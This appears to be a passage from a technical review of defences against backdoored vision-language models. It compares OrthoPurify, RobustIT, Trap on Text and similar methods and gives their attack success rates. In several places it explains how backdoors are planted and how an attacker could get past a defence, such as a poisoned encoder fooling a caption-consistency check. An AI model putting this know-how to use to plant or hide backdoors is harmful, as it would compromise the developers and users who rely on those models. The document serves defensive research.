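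Yang and colleagues also tested OrthoPurify on BadVision, with only the encoder backdoored. The ASR fell from 96.9 to 6.8 per cent, close to the 2.7 per cent rate at which clean images produced the target. The clean caption score rose from 121.1 to 123.1. This appears to be the only published experiment that removes a backdoor from a compromised encoder inside a VLM. The trigger was BadVision's optimised noise, and they tested no stripes or other low-frequency patterns. Their method does not analyse the trigger, so smoothness by itself should make little difference. But if a smooth trigger forces the attacker to change the encoder more, the backdoor may spread over more directions, and ten directions might not be enough to remove it. With only three, several ordinary backdoors survived.

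OrthoPurify was also tested against an attacker who knows the method and penalises any change outside the clean directions. The defender responded by lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees. When the penalty was mild enough for the backdoor to work, OrthoPurify removed it completely. A slightly stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor without any defence.

Plain fine-tuning on clean data works less well than OrthoPurify. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 clean captioning examples left the attack success rate (ASR) above 83 per cent for five of the six projector backdoors. On Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning for question answering cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.2 per cent, but it also cut the clean score from 83.6 to 8.7. This fine-tuning took about 25 minutes on two graphics cards, while OrthoPurify took 46 seconds on one.

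OrthoPurify requires the original weights, which limits it more than any of these results do. When an attacker has altered a public encoder, a developer who can obtain the original can use that instead. Repairing the altered copy is worthwhile if it has gained something valuable, such as extra training on medical images. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, no clean original exists, so the subtraction cannot be done.

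Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, observe that backdoored projectors react much more strongly to small disturbances than clean ones. Their method restores the pretrained weights of only the output channels that react most, which brings the ASR close to zero. Because it repairs the projector, it could suit a backdoor like that of Prodhan and colleagues, but it would leave a compromised encoder unchanged.

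### Defences during instruction tuning

Other defences aim to stop a VLM from learning a backdoor from poisoned tuning examples. A backdoor inherited from the encoder is in the model before tuning starts, and the tuning data can be entirely clean. In that case, a defence that searches the data for suspicious links between images and answers will find none.

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, describe a method called RobustIT. It trains only the adapter (the counterpart of a projector in their model) and the language model's word embeddings. A backdoor learned from tuning data depends on the trigger looking the same every time, so RobustIT penalises the model when small changes to the input change its internal representation:

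$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{tuning}}+\alpha\left(\lVert H(x)-H(A(x))\rVert^2+\lVert E(t)-E(A'(t))\rVert^2\right)
$$

$H$ is the adapter's output for image $x$, and $E$ is the embedding of the text $t$. $A$ changes the image's colours or flips it left to right, while $A'$ drops words from the text or replaces them with synonyms. A second mechanism keeps a running average of how strongly each adapter channel responds and switches off the most responsive half, because backdoored adapters tend to have a few unusually active channels.

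Xun and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the tuning data and used a frozen, clean CLIP encoder. On COCO, RobustIT reduced the attack success rate of SIG's stripes from 32.3 to 0.9 per cent and that of Blended from 95.4 to 0.9 per cent. An unattacked model produces the target at about the same rate. On clean images, the caption score rose from 48.0 to 55.3. In a separate test, RobustIT's two mechanisms together added 14 per cent to the training time.

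The stripes were already a weak attack at this poisoning rate, and the left-right flip happens to disrupt them. It turns the wave $\sin(2\pi fq/W)$ into its negative, which swaps the bright and dark stripes. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a wave that is symmetric about the middle of the picture, but the colour changes would still vary its strength.

RobustIT would probably do little against a compromised encoder. Clean tuning data contain no triggered images, so the penalty never acts on the trigger. The channels that carry the false features are also not necessarily unusually active.

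*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a backdoored model gives the same fixed answer even when part of the picture changes. During tuning, the model processes each image twice, once intact and once after a random patch covering 1 to 5 per cent of the area has been masked or scrambled. One loss term keeps the internal features of the two versions close, so that the model doesn't depend on a small region. Another penalises the model if its predicted words are too similar for both versions. Since this could make the predictions erratic, a third term discourages overconfidence.

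The defence had modest results. With 5 per cent of the tuning data poisoned, it cut the attack success rate of the LowFrequency trigger from 98.9 to 38.7 per cent on the VLM OpenFlamingo. The trigger still succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time on Otter and 40.1 per cent on BLIP-2, two other VLMs. The Blended trigger still succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time on OpenFlamingo. Fang and colleagues describe LowFrequency as a change to an image's low frequencies, but the trigger of that name in Liang and colleagues' study may have been a high-frequency pattern.

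On clean images, the caption score dropped from 98.9 to 89.4, probably in part because the method penalises similar answers. A good caption should be much the same whether or not a small patch is missing, so the penalty acts on correct answers too. Removing a patch of this size would also leave at least 95 per cent of a smooth, image-wide trigger in place.

*BYORn*, presented at ICML, changes the answers in the tuning data. An attacker's answer often makes no sense for its image and question. The method uses the pretrained model to spot such answers and replaces them with ones the model generates, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer.

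A backdoored encoder could mislead this check. An attacker who controls both the encoder and some tuning data could pair a triggered street scene with a caption about a cat. If the encoder's backdoor already gives the scene cat-like features, the caption would match those features, pass the check and stay in the data. A replacement caption generated by the model might also describe a cat.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, proposes Trap on Text, a defence that is also meant for companies that tune models on customers' data but works after tuning. For each query, it replaces every token of the question with a random one and runs the model again. A clean model usually gives a different and less confident answer to the nonsense question, whereas a backdoored model repeats the attacker's phrase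 with the same confidence when the trigger is present. The method flags a query if the two answers share a long enough phrase and the average uncertainty of the predicted words barely changes.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the tuning data. On science questions, Trap on Text cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended in LLaVA-1.5 from 99.7 per cent to zero without reducing clean accuracy. When the attacker used several rewordings of the target answer, the ASR was 4.5 per cent. Detection depends on the backdoor giving a fixed answer, though. BadVision's false answers change with the question, so a nonsense question would probably produce a different answer and the query would look clean. An earlier method from the same group, *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), cleans the tuning data itself and needs no trusted examples.

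Xun et al., Fang et al. and Rong et al. all planted their backdoors through the tuning data, so their results apply to a developer who uses a clean encoder but does not trust the instruction examples.

### Options for a team that needs a third-party encoder

A team that has to use someone else's encoder can first compare its weights with the official release, which takes almost no effort and works for any trigger. If the weights differ and the team doesn't need the changes, it can switch to the official version. If the official release may itself be poisoned, the team has to repair the encoder without a clean reference.

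The table sets out what each repair or defence requires, and which of its published tests comes closest to a low-frequency trigger.

| Step | What it requires | Closest test to a low-frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP or Perturb and Recover | About 500,000 clean pairs; 6–7 points of clean accuracy in the stripes test | SIG's stripes in CLIP, only partly removed |
| InverTune | 50,000 clean images, the matching text encoder and a list of possible targets; 4 points of clean accuracy in the stripes test | SIG's stripes in CLIP, almost completely removed |
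| OrthoPurify | The original weights and 64 clean examples; less than a minute for a projector | Blended in the projector; noise in the encoder |
| RobustIT | 14% more training time | SIG's stripes from poisoned tuning data, with a clean encoder |
| Trap on Text | A second answer to every query, and access to the model's word probabilities | Blended from poisoned tuning data, with a clean encoder |

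InverTune has the best published results for an encoder that may have been poisoned in pretraining, but they come from backdoors added to an already trained CLIP, and from stripe triggers that repeat several times across the picture. A trigger made of a single slow gradient could be harder to reconstruct, and if the search found nothing, the team would not know whether it had failed or the encoder was clean.

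The team can reduce this uncertainty by planting a smooth-trigger backdoor in a spare copy of the encoder, repairing that copy and checking whether the trigger still works. Liu and Zhang's targeted attack on an encoder took about eight hours, which gives a rough idea of how long the planting would take. The spare copy should then go through the same projector training and instruction tuning as the real encoder, because some backdoors seem to disappear after a repair but return during later training.
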